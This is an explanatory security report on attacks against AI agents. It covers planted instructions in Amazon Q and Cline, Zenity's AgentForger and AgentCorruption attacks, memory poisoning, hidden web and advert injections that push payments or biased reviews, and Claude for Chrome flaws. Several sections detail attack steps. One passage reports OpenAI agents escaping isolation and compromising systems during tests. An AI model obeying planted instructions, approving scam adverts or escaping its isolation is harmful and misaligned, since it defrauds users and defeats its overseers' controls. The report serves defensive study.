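At Amazon, a conventional token theft allowed an attacker to plant an instruction for an AI. The Cline attack probably happened in the reverse order, with an instruction to an AI leading to a conventional theft of tokens.

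Because the planted instruction shipped inside the product, the extension would have given it to Q as though the developer had typed it, with confirmation already switched off. A model trained to distrust text in files and web pages would have had no reason to distrust this. It might still have refused the request, but that is not a safe thing to rely on. The useful defences limit who can change the product, for example through a token with narrower permissions or a rule that a second person must approve anything that enters a release. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem" here and blamed badly managed credentials. He is right about how the attacker got in, but the damage would have depended on an assistant that could delete things without asking.

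An attacker needs no access to plant an instruction from outside. They can post an issue, and post another if the first fails. But the instruction reaches only agents that read it, and the attacker can use it to do only what those agents can do, so restricting the agent helps a great deal. A bot that sorts reports doesn't need a command line, and Khan recommended limiting Cline's bot to reading files and a few GitHub functions.

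AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that instructions in a malicious file could also make Amazon Q run certain commands without a person's confirmation. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a related problem that didn't require deceiving a model. If a developer opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that a tool started this way could inherit the developer's cloud credentials, and that Amazon has no evidence of attacks.

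Cline now attaches a cryptographic statement to each release, identifying the source code version and build it came from. This would expose a package that someone published from elsewhere with a stolen token, but it would not have exposed the bad version of Amazon Q. Amazon's own system built that version from Amazon's own code, so the statement would have been accurate.

### Telling sabotage from accident

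Agents can also destroy data without an attacker. Suppose the marketplace's catalogue agent is asked to delete old test listings, but mistakes four thousand live listings for tests and deletes them. The loss is the same as if a supplier had planted the instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that limits on an agent's actions should hold whether the cause is manipulation, model error or a model's misaligned goals. This is sound advice for prevention, because a block on mass deletion works whatever the cause.

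How a company should recover depends on whether the damage was accidental. After an accident, it can restore its backup and reduce the agent's permissions. If the damage was sabotage, the attacker may still hold a token or have left something else behind, and the company would be unwise to restore the system before checking for these.

The agent makes the same tool call whether the deletion was sabotage or a mistake, so an investigator has to find out what the model had read before it made the call. Text from an outsider that asks for the deletion suggests sabotage. If the model had read only its owner's request and the company's own files, a mistake is more likely. If the agent has a memory, the investigator has to check that too. Goel recommends logging an agent's decisions as well as its tool calls, which makes this reconstruction possible. The investigator can also run a copy of the agent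 several times with the suspicious text and several times without it. Since models don't behave identically each time, a difference between the two sets is good evidence but not proof.

Even an instruction to delete files may be innocent. A project's documentation may tell programmers to empty a folder before each build, and an agent may empty the wrong one. Signs of concealment are harder to explain as accidents. The person who tampered with Amazon Q kept the planted code out of tests and reused the description of someone else's change. These steps show that the tampering was deliberate, but not that the attacker wanted the deletion to succeed.

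Some of this evidence is easily lost. The attacker asked Q to keep a list of its deletions, but that list would have been on the machine Q was erasing. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing the attacker's activity from GitHub, and Zenity Labs could reconstruct the deleted posts only because a public archive had kept copies.

Some incidents stem from an AI agent's own behavior rather than from outside sabotage or an ordinary mistake. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how OpenAI's agents, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigator who looked only for a planted instruction would miss this kind of cause.

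### Losses so far

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker causing large losses by steering an AI system into sabotage. The known harm at Cline was an unwanted program on some machines and the work of removing it, and the known harm at Amazon was smaller. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates the destruction of data through an agent's tools as "realized" and gives Amazon Q as a case, although the attempt there destroyed no data. Researchers' findings lean towards theft. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on agents and classes every one as, among other things, a failure to control where information flows.

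The lack of known cases is stronger evidence that there were none here than it was for Copilot, because a company will notice within minutes that its database is gone. Some cases could still be hidden, because companies don't always publish the cause of a failure, and a saboteur might want the damage to look like the agent's mistake.

Attackers may also have little reason to destroy things, since it is easier to make money from stolen credentials than from deleting a database. Both attackers could have done more harm than they did. Whoever held Cline's token could have sent almost any program to those 4,000 or so downloaders, and Bargury thinks the person who tampered with Q could have put a backdoor on every machine that used the affected AWS tools. The losses stayed small largely because one attacker's code contained an error and the other chose to install a fairly harmless program.

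## Flaws in OpenAI's and Amazon's agent platforms, 2026: from one foothold to many agents

In 2026 the security company Zenity published two attacks on services that companies use to build and run AI agents. With AgentForger, an outsider could plant a new agent inside a company that used OpenAI's Workspace Agents. With AgentCorruption, an outsider who manipulated one agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore could take over the company's other agents in the same cloud account and region. Zenity carried out both attacks as tests, and there are no reports of real victims.

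### What an agent platform adds

An agent platform lets ordinary staff make as many agents as they like, whereas Microsoft supplied Copilot ready-made and Cline's developers set up their own issue bot. A finance manager at the imaginary marketplace might describe, in plain English, an agent that reads refund requests every morning, compares them with order records and posts a summary in her team's chat.

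OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that run in the cloud, follow schedules, use connected apps and files, and improve as teams use them. Security Point Break's *OpenAI workspace agents push ChatGPT into enterprise team workflows* (2026) covers the April launch and presents sharing as the main change from OpenAI's earlier custom chatbots, because a whole department can use one persistent agent.

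These useful features also help attackers. A scheduled agent acts when nobody is watching. A new agent can start with connections that somebody approved earlier for a different purpose, and memory carries what an agent read one day into its later work. When many agents run in one account, a mistake in dividing their permissions can let an attacker who controls one agent control the rest.

### AgentForger: a link that built an agent

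Staff create a Workspace Agent by chatting with a builder, which is itself an AI agent. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1*, a user normally picks a template, describes the job, reviews the settings, connects tools, decides which actions need approval, tests the result and publishes it. These steps give the user several chances to notice a problem.

The researchers found that a link could do nearly all of this for her. It led to the real builder page on ChatGPT's site, and its URL could specify a template and include an opening instruction. The page submitted that instruction as soon as it loaded, under the account of whoever had clicked, and the builder then completed the remaining steps. In the demonstration, the link came in an email offering a time-saving agent template.

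Zenity classes this as cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a link or page from elsewhere makes a victim's browser send a request to a site where she is logged in, and the site acts as if she had meant to send it. The standard defence is for the site to put an unpredictable value, which an attacker writing a link can't know, into its own forms and refuse any request without it. The researchers found no CSRF protection in the builder.

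AgentForger exploited an old kind of web bug, the forged request, but a single request could do much more than before. A classic forged request does one thing, such as change a delivery address. AgentForger's went to an AI agent that could carry out a long list of tasks, so the attacker needed only one. SearchLeak also began with a link that carried instructions, but it ended when Copilot finished its answer, whereas AgentForger left a working agent behind. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that Zenity considers this a new class of attack.

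Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, had a related flaw. It waits for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold Security found that it didn't check that the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another browser extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. As with OpenAI's builder, the software treated a signal that anyone could produce as proof of what the user wanted.

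### Why no consent screen appeared

When users first connect Outlook to ChatGPT, they must approve access on a consent screen. The victim had already done this during normal use, and the new agent used the existing connection, so no consent screen appeared. The planted instruction also required the builder to leave out any service she hadn't yet connected, since a new connection would have brought up the screen.

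When a user connects her mailbox to ChatGPT to ask about her appointments, her consent covers ChatGPT in general rather than one agent. She has in effect also given access to any agent that somebody later builds under her account. OpenAI could ask for consent separately for each agent, though people often click through such screens.

A second safeguard should have limited what the agent could do with its access. Workspace Agents are set by default to "Always ask" for actions such as sending mail, so the user has to approve each one. But the builder could change this setting when told to, and the attacker's planted instruction was to choose "Never ask", which would let the agent take these actions without approval.

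The builder then published the agent and started it in Preview Mode. This mode ran the agent on the victim's real accounts with the new approval settings, though users might reasonably assume a preview is only a test.

The attack worked only on someone who was logged in to ChatGPT, could use Workspace Agents, had connected at least one service and clicked the link. Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), says that any organisation using Workspace Agents was exposed until the fix. That is fair if it means that any of them might have had an employee who met these conditions, but an organisation with no connected services faced little risk.

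### Orders every five minutes

In the demonstration, the builder also set up twelve hourly schedules for the agent, spaced five minutes apart, so it ran 288 times a day. Each time, the agent searched the victim's Outlook for messages from the attacker's address with an agreed word in the subject line, followed the instructions in them, and emailed back the results. The victim didn't have to click anything again or even open ChatGPT.

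The agent was checking the victim's inbox, although The Decoder's opening sentence says it was the attacker's. The attacker therefore needed no access to anything and could give the agent orders by emailing the victim.

In Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2*, researchers asked the agent to map the organisation, and it combined mail, chats, files and calendars into a report on staff, their roles and current projects. When they asked it to find anything important, it returned the terms of a planned merger or acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned missed revenue and job cuts, and a list of employees with their pay. It also found a database password in Slack, which an attacker could have used to move laterally into a system the agent couldn't reach.

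The permissions that allowed this espionage also allowed the first steps of fraud. The agent sent the victim's colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name, asking them to confirm their login on a fake Microsoft page. The researchers also tested a request to approve a transfer of $242,500. They tested only whether the agent would produce such messages, so the result doesn't show whether a finance department would have paid.

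To get the agent to search for passwords, the researchers told it that it was taking part in a graded exercise in preventing data leaks. They may have added this story because the model was less likely to comply with a plain request. If so, an attacker whose first email failed could send another with a different story five minutes later. Zenity doesn't report how many attempts its tests took.

The victim would probably have had some sign of the attack, although Zenity says she would have had none and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls the agent invisible. The link opened the builder on her screen, and Zenity's pictures show it working. The attacker's instructions then arrived in her inbox, where she might have noticed them unless the agent deleted them first.

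### OpenAI's repair

Zenity reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June, far faster than it had fixed ZombieAgent. Zenity disclosed the flaw publicly on 23 July. Workspace Agents had launched in April, so the flaw was probably open for six or seven weeks.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI removed the part of the URL that carried the instruction. This is a stronger fix than showing users the instruction and asking them to confirm it, because a busy employee might well do so. Users can no longer share links that start the builder with a request already filled in, but that is a minor loss.

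The removal dealt with only one of the two causes that Zenity identified. The other was that the builder could change approvals and schedules based on the same text that described the agent's job. Neither Zenity's account nor The Decoder's mentions a change to that. An attacker who finds another way to get text to the builder, perhaps in a document that an employee asks it to work from, could turn approvals off again. A switch outside the chat that only a person can operate would prevent this.

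Closing the entry point also would not by itself have removed any agents that attackers had already created. OpenAI was well placed to look for them, since the instruction was part of a web address that its servers received and probably logged. It doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it looked.

### AgentCorruption: from a chat window to cloud credentials

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is meant more for programmers. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes it as a managed service for building, deploying and coordinating agents on AWS, where customers write code instead of filling in a form. A company might use it for both a public support chatbot and agents that only its staff can use.

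Zenity's researchers presented AgentCorruption at the SecTor conference in Toronto on 8 October 2026. *AgentCorruption* (2026), on the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it, begins with a public agent that has an ordinary tool for fetching web pages. The agent runs on a small virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. A metadata service at an internal address gives temporary credentials to any program on the machine that requests them. The agent could reach this address, which is closed to outsiders.

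The researchers told the agent to fetch the internal address as if it were a web page, and the agent acted as a confused deputy by returning the keys. A better-trained model might have refused. Ordinary code in the fetching tool could have blocked internal addresses regardless of the model's output, and blocking them on the virtual machine's network would have covered every tool.

### One role for every agent

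What the keys could do depended on a role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions that a program takes on while it runs. AgentCore's default role covered much more than the agent that used it. It applied to every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and the same region, meaning one of the geographic areas into which AWS divides its data centres. With the public agent's keys, the researchers could:

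- list the other agents and send them requests;
- read their conversations with users;
- download their packaged software, including the source code;
- take passwords, keys and OAuth tokens from the agents' settings and from AWS Secrets Manager, where companies store such things;
- change the agents' long-term memory.

According to Spcnet.it's article, the attack stayed within one customer's account, though the headline's mention of all the agents in a region makes it sound as though one company's chatbot could have exposed its competitors.

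The separate virtual machines were meant to isolate the agents, but the shared role let one agent reach the others through AWS's normal management functions. Suppose the marketplace runs its public support assistant and an agent that prepares sellers' payouts in the same account. Only finance staff are meant to talk to the payout agent, so its builders may not have worried much about malicious messages. An attacker who starts in the support chat could use the shared role to send instructions to the payout agent.

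Lateral movement could extend beyond the agents, because the tokens in their settings give access to other companies' services. Somebody has to replace each token, as with the keys in Cloudflare's support cases. Spcnet.it says the researchers could "in theory" have reached credentials with wider powers in the organisation, so they did not demonstrate that step.

Zenity sells protection for such systems. Zenity (2025) announced its product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before it reported these flaws to AWS. But other security companies found similarly broad permissions in AgentCore, which supports Zenity's central finding.

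### Why poisoned memory outlasts the attack

An agent's long-term memory is a store of notes that its software adds to the prompt in later conversations. Memory poisoning means putting instructions or false information among those notes. Zenity's researchers wrote an instruction into an agent's memory, and the agent forwarded its later conversations to a destination they controlled.

The stolen keys were temporary, so a thief would have had to keep obtaining new ones. A note planted in the agent's memory doesn't expire unless the company sets a time limit. Even if AWS repaired the metadata service and the customer canceled every key and narrowed the role's permissions, the agent would still read the note at the start of its next conversation. The model can't distinguish it from a note the agent saved after a legitimate conversation.

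The people affected may never have had contact with the attacker. In the marketplace example, the attacker adds a note to the payout agent's memory saying that a seller has changed banks and giving a new account number. Three weeks later, a finance employee asks the agent to prepare the month's payouts, and it uses the attacker's account. An investigator who reads that day's conversation finds only a routine request.

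ZombieAgent persisted this way, using instructions from a shared file. Zenity had also planted "malicious memories" in ChatGPT in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to 'Silent Hijacking,' Security Researchers Warn*. In both cases the attacker had to get the model to store the text, and a more suspicious model might have declined. In AgentCorruption, the researchers could use the stolen keys to write to the store directly. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* stresses that the same kind of access lets an attacker steer other agents without sending them a message.

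The problem extends beyond Amazon and OpenAI. Constantin's July 2026 article lists poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days. In August, Tenet Security reported that attackers could leave backdoors in a coding agent's memory, configuration and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Both articles also describe researchers' findings rather than known thefts.

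AgentForger's schedules also gave an attacker lasting access, but they would be easier to remove than poisoned notes in an agent's memory. An administrator can check a list of settings for anything that runs every five minutes, while a poisoned note is an ordinary sentence among perhaps thousands. If the company has recorded when each note arrived and which user or program wrote it, it can delete the ones from the period of the attack. Otherwise it may have to erase the agent's whole memory, including everything useful.

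### Amazon's repairs

Zenity reported the flaws to AWS on 25 December 2025. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, which draws on reporting by The Register, AWS had moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service by February 2026. But the excessive permissions remained until at least September, more than eight months after Zenity's report.

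The old metadata service answered any simple request. The new one gives credentials only to a program that has first obtained a session token, which takes a different kind of request that a tool that only fetches web pages normally can't make. This makes the theft much harder, but an agent that can run its own code might still manage it.

The narrower role does more to contain an attack. Spcnet.it reports that the default role no longer lets an agent send requests to other agents, read their private conversations or retrieve secrets from Secrets Manager without restriction. Someone who steals one agent's keys should now get roughly the access that agent needs for its own work. Between February and September, customers with the old role relied on nobody finding another way to steal the keys.

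The two accounts differ on how far the first repair went. SC Media says AgentCore now uses only the new metadata service, while Spcnet.it says the new service is the default for new deployments. If Spcnet.it is right, agents deployed before the change may still use the old service. Roles already in customers' accounts may also be unchanged, since a new default usually doesn't alter existing roles.

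Spcnet.it reports no known criminal use of the attack. This is only moderately reassuring, because requests made with stolen keys and the default role would have looked much like an agent's normal activity.

### A flaw or a customer's configuration?

AWS customers control the roles in their own accounts and can replace a default role with a narrower one. On one view, then, the permissions worked as written, and a company that left them in place had configured its agents badly. Spcnet.it found no entry for AgentCorruption in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. SecureW2 describes the broad permissions as "Not a bug — a default" and says there is no CVE to look for.

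Two other AgentCore problems did get CVE numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes how researchers at BeyondTrust ran commands in an AgentCore sandbox, an isolated space for running code, by disguising them as the name of a software package. AWS scored both flaws 7.3 out of 10 for severity. They were clear coding errors, because a package name should never run as a command, whereas it is harder to say exactly when a set of permissions becomes too broad.

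Customers often didn't choose those permissions, though. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit that AWS offered for AgentCore. The toolkit automatically created roles with privileges across the whole account, and such a role could compromise every other agent. Unit 42 attributes these defaults to a preference for easy deployment over least privilege. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a test in which one agent with the toolkit's role attacked another in the same account along four paths. Mitigant also notes that users are now advised to replace the toolkit with a newer command-line tool.

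"Configuration" is a fair label when a company writes an overly broad role itself, but a poor one for permissions that AWS wrote and supplied as defaults. AWS's decision to narrow them suggests that it came to see them as a mistake. The label also matters in practice, because security teams use CVE numbers to find out what they need to repair, and a quiet change to a default doesn't prompt them to check the agents they already have.

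BeyondTrust's researchers reached credentials by a completely different method, but what those credentials could do again depended on the permissions that came with them, which is why the role matters so much however an attacker gets in. BeyondTrust also found a way around AWS's first fix for the package-name flaw, so customers can't count on every entry point staying closed.

AWS has since moved towards separating agents from each other. On 1 December 2026 it announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). In August it had advised customers to let the services behind an agent decide what each user may see, according to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026). Separate identities make it much easier to give each agent a narrow role,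 but someone still has to define that role.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should have no more permissions than that employee, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). That rule would have helped against AgentCorruption, where an anonymous chatbot visitor could use permissions that no visitor should have. It would not have stopped AgentForger, because the forged agent never exceeded the permissions of the employee who clicked the link. Garman expects many jobs to need less access than the employee has, but in AgentForger the attacker also wrote the text that defined the agent's job.

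## Hidden instructions in web pages and adverts: fraud in the wild

Zenity's researchers attacked OpenAI's and Amazon's agent platforms as a test, but other people are already hiding instructions for AI systems in ordinary web pages and adverts, some of them for money. This is indirect prompt injection aimed at any AI system that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Several teams searched the live web for such text in 2026 and found thousands of attempts, most of them crude, but far less evidence that any had worked.

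### How common the instructions are

The fullest count is in an academic paper, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), taken from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and then discarded tutorials and news articles that only quoted them. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

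The researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then sorted all 15,387 by purpose. Some injections had more than one:

- disrupting the AI system: 8,894 (58%)
- keeping AI systems from using personal or copyrighted text: 4,093 (27%)
- exposing bots, for instance by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply: 3,096 (20%)
- overriding the AI's instructions for no clear purpose: 2,632 (17%)
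- manipulating reputations, including search results and reviews: 1,521 (10%)
- stealing data: 13 (under 0.1%)

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, reputation manipulation and data theft as offensive, which probably makes the web look more criminal than it is. Most of the disruptive injections (8,469) only request garbage, such as random numbers. Site operators placed 78% of all injections on their own sites, and many were probably trying to annoy companies that copy their pages. The researchers have no category for forced payments, which suggests these were rare or absent.

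Google searched the same archive, which holds two to three billion pages in each monthly edition, and published its findings in April 2026. It used software to find pages with known phrases and its Gemini model to assess whether the text was out of place, and people then checked the results. Google found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep AI systems away, and some attempts at theft and destruction. Google gives no counts or shares for these categories.

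Google's only figure for prevalence is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give a starting number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive's editions also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

The percentages in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, come from telemetry that Palo Alto Networks' systems collect. The most common aim of the hidden instructions was to make an AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), which is the category closest to a prank. Destroying data came second (14.2%) and getting harmful content past AI moderation came third (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no share for search manipulation and no total for malicious cases. It also doesn't say how many cases it counted, so 9.5% could be only a few cases.

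Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's intent, not by how likely the attack is to succeed. A hidden instruction to delete an AI system's database therefore counts as critical, even if no AI system with a database ever reads it.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified cases, including financial fraud, which the security company found by searching for four phrases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers the Google and Forcepoint reports and describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps, which is an exaggeration if only eight pages in a million contain one.

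The real number could be much higher, though. A careful criminal would avoid the best-known phrases and could show the hidden text only to visitors that look like AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. Such searches probably miss skilled attackers more often than pranksters, so the small share of fraud among the results isn't very reassuring. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

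Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection against these attacks, which is a reason to give the academic count more weight. Google sells both AI models and security services, so its interests are mixed. It judged most of what it found to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They gave 100 pages containing injections to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial models.

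Models also followed hidden instructions more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of runs) than when they received it with its structure (about 1%). Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a line was hidden, so the model sees it as an ordinary sentence. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

A low success rate can still be profitable, because leaving a planted instruction in place costs nothing. About two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also stored a year earlier already contained an injection then. But the test doesn't show how often payment fraud would succeed, because the models had no tools. Getting an agent to buy something usually takes several steps, whereas one wrong answer is enough to spoil a summary.

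### Getting a scam advert past an AI reviewer

Online platforms increasingly have AI systems check adverts before people see them. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 hidden attempts to stop an AI reviewer from rejecting it. In some, the scammer claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert. In others, the scammer imitated the reviewer's data format to fill in the verdict.

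The 24 attempts used different disguises, so one might reach the model even if a filter removed the rest. The scammer had numbered and labelled each attempt in the code, apparently while working through a list of known techniques.

An AI that reviews adverts has to read text written by the advertiser it is judging. The reviewer may have almost no permissions, perhaps only to answer "approved" or "rejected". But the platform applies that answer for all its users, so one wrong approval can let a scam reach a very large audience.

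Users who buy the glasses lose their money. Honest advertisers also lose, because they compete with the scam for space and people come to trust adverts less. The platform has to deal with the complaints, but it also collects the scammer's fee, which may weaken its incentive to check adverts carefully.

Unit 42 presents this case as the first real-world bypass of AI advert review, but acknowledges later in the same report that it knows of no confirmed success against an advert checker in actual use. The case is good evidence only that a scammer tried to get an advert past review.

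### Steering an agent towards a payment

Another page that Unit 42 found offers a pair of running shoes for $45, supposedly half price. The page also contains off-screen text, worded as an urgent system override, with instructions for any AI agent to buy the shoes immediately, preferably by credit card. Other sites hide instructions for agents to make a donation, take out a paid subscription or send $5,000 through PayPal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites that try to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

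For the fraud to work, an agent has to read the page, follow the hidden text, open the payment page, have a card or a logged-in account to pay with, and complete the purchase without asking its user. Most AI systems that read web pages today would fail at one of these steps. A shopping agent whose user has just asked it to buy running shoes is the most exposed. It already has the card and permission to spend, so the hidden text only has to change which shoes it chooses. The purchase would then look much like the one the user wanted.

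The user bears the loss first. She can dispute the charge, but fraud may be hard to show because her own agent paid with her card. If the bank or payment service refunds her, either that company or the merchant bears the loss instead. Cryptocurrency payments usually cannot be reversed.

Some of these pages may not be serious attempts at theft. The request for $5,000 appeared on two sites with whimsical names, and the PayPal account had the same name as one of them. A serious thief would probably ask for less and choose an account harder to connect to the site. Unit 42 still rates the case as high severity because of the intent.

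An AI system can also help a fraudster even if it can't make payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that the security company Barracuda published on 7 October 2026. In one example, hidden text in an invoice email tells an AI assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. If the employee reads the summary and sends the money herself, her employer bears the loss. She might have distrusted the email, but the request now appears to come from her own assistant.

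Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that combined hidden instructions with an ordinary malicious attachment, so the attackers had a second chance if one approach failed. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was or whether anyone lost money.

### Biasing recommendations

Injections with an obvious commercial motive most often target recommendations. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 1,040 promote a product or other content and 502 demand positive reviews. The hidden CV line that David C used to explain prompt injection also occurs in practice, with 48 injections promoting a job candidate.

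Unit 42 found hidden text on a Costa Rican spa's website that instructs AI systems to write only praise and to claim advantages over competitors. If an assistant obeys, a user who asks it for a good spa gets an advert that looks like independent advice. The user may get a worse massage, and competing spas lose a customer without learning why. The company that runs the assistant is also harmed because its recommendations become less useful.

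A more harmful example is a site that impersonates a well-known betting company. A visible but easy to overlook line in its footer describes it as the only trusted official site for users in India. A user who follows an assistant's recommendation to use the site could give her password and money to an impostor. The real company loses customers and perhaps some of its reputation.

Self-praise on business websites and search-engine manipulation are both old practices. Google reports that some of the more elaborate prompt injections seem to come from automated marketing software, so people who manipulate search results appear to be adapting to AI. Self-promotion becomes deceptive when a business secretly tells the user's assistant to leave out criticism.

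Limiting an assistant's permissions does nothing to prevent this kind of manipulation, which only requires the assistant to write an answer. A successful attempt would also be very hard to notice, since a biased recommendation looks like any other.

### Tools for sale

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The article drew on *Notes from Underground*, research that the security company Proofpoint had published in July. According to Proofpoint, sellers on closed criminal forums offer subscriptions from about $150 a month for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions.

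A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before she accepts it. An assistant that summarises her week then reads the invitation's hidden text without any action from her, much as Copilot read the email in EchoLeak. The criminals also plan to put instructions into adverts that load on other people's websites, such as in an image's text description. One sample contains an instruction for the agent to search the user's files for passwords. The website's owner might not know that the advert was targeting visitors.

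The forum posts are evidence that the sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work or that anybody has bought one. Criminals who advertise to other criminals have good reason to exaggerate. Proofpoint doubts that one of the products works, because the hidden text sits in a part of the PDF file that an AI agent may never process.

Proofpoint also writes that criminals' shift towards attacking AI systems has been smaller than many security leaders expected. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works well. This admission is fairly credible because Proofpoint sells email security and would benefit from a more alarming story.

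### How exposed a browsing agent is: Claude for Chrome

A browsing agent is a much more valuable target than a model that only summarises pages, because it works in a browser where its user is already logged in. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays Zenity Labs' warning that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension has continuous access to services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity. More than 3 million people use the extension, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. The security company Koi showed that a malicious website could give Claude instructions without the user clicking anything, a flaw Anthropic has since patched.

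In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a way to attack Claude through a malicious browser extension rather than a web page. If the user has installed the extension, it can run a script on Claude's website and fake the click that starts one of Claude's built-in tasks. The extension doesn't need permission to read the user's email, because Claude already has it. According to OffSeq, the attacker can't add their own instructions. But the tasks can do more than read email. In one that TechRadar describes, Claude looks through the inbox for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links.

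The Hacker News (2026) points out that, by default, the user still has to approve the task in a box on her screen. In the "Act without asking" mode, Claude reads the data silently, and Constantin reports that Manifold raises its rating from high to critical for that mode. The approval box gives some protection, but not much, because the request comes from Claude itself and looks normal.

Manifold reported its findings to Anthropic on 21 May, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026). In the same month, Anthropic had restricted other extensions to the fixed list of tasks in response to an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which let them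 send Claude any instruction. Manifold objects that this limits what an extension can request but does not check who is making the request.

The second report concerned a setting in a web address that could bypass permission checks. Anthropic classed it as informational, saying that only its own systems create such addresses. That is a weak reason if, as TechRadar reports, Claude accepts the setting no matter which script wrote the address. However, OffSeq notes that an attacker can't exploit this weakness on its own.

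Manifold only demonstrated the attack. It found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, which came eight versions after its report and was the current release in early July. OffSeq says that Anthropic is tracking the faked click as part of a broader issue. This could explain why Anthropic closed the individual report, but users had no date for a fix.

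## Limiting what an AI system can do: permissions, approvals and separation of data from instructions

Companies can use training and filters to try to stop their agents from following planted instructions. These measures have made the best models much harder for attackers to steer, but some attacks still succeed. Permissions, approvals and the separation of data from instructions limit the harm an agent can do if it follows planted instructions. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so the wording of an email doesn't affect them.

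### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that a sentence on a web page counts for less than a request from the user. Researchers often measure the result with AgentDojo, a test with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, the chat service Slack, banking and travel. It also has 35 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send money, and plants them as instructions in the material the agent reads.

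*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. With no added defence, across 949 combinations of task and attack, GPT-4.1 did what the attacker wanted in 36.1% of runs, while the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did so in 1.5% and 0% respectively. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the test rather than immunity to stronger ones.

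Results from other tests are less reassuring. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. It also cites the TRAP benchmark, where the rates for six leading models were 13% to 43%. The same model can also do much worse on a harder test. Meta SecAlign, trained specifically to resist injection, followed 1.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo but 9.0% of those in *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks change more as the agent works. Its task completion rate fell from about 80% to 53.4%.

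An attack's success rate means little without the test conditions. Even at a rate of 0.5%, an attacker who sent the same email to 1,000 companies would succeed about five times.

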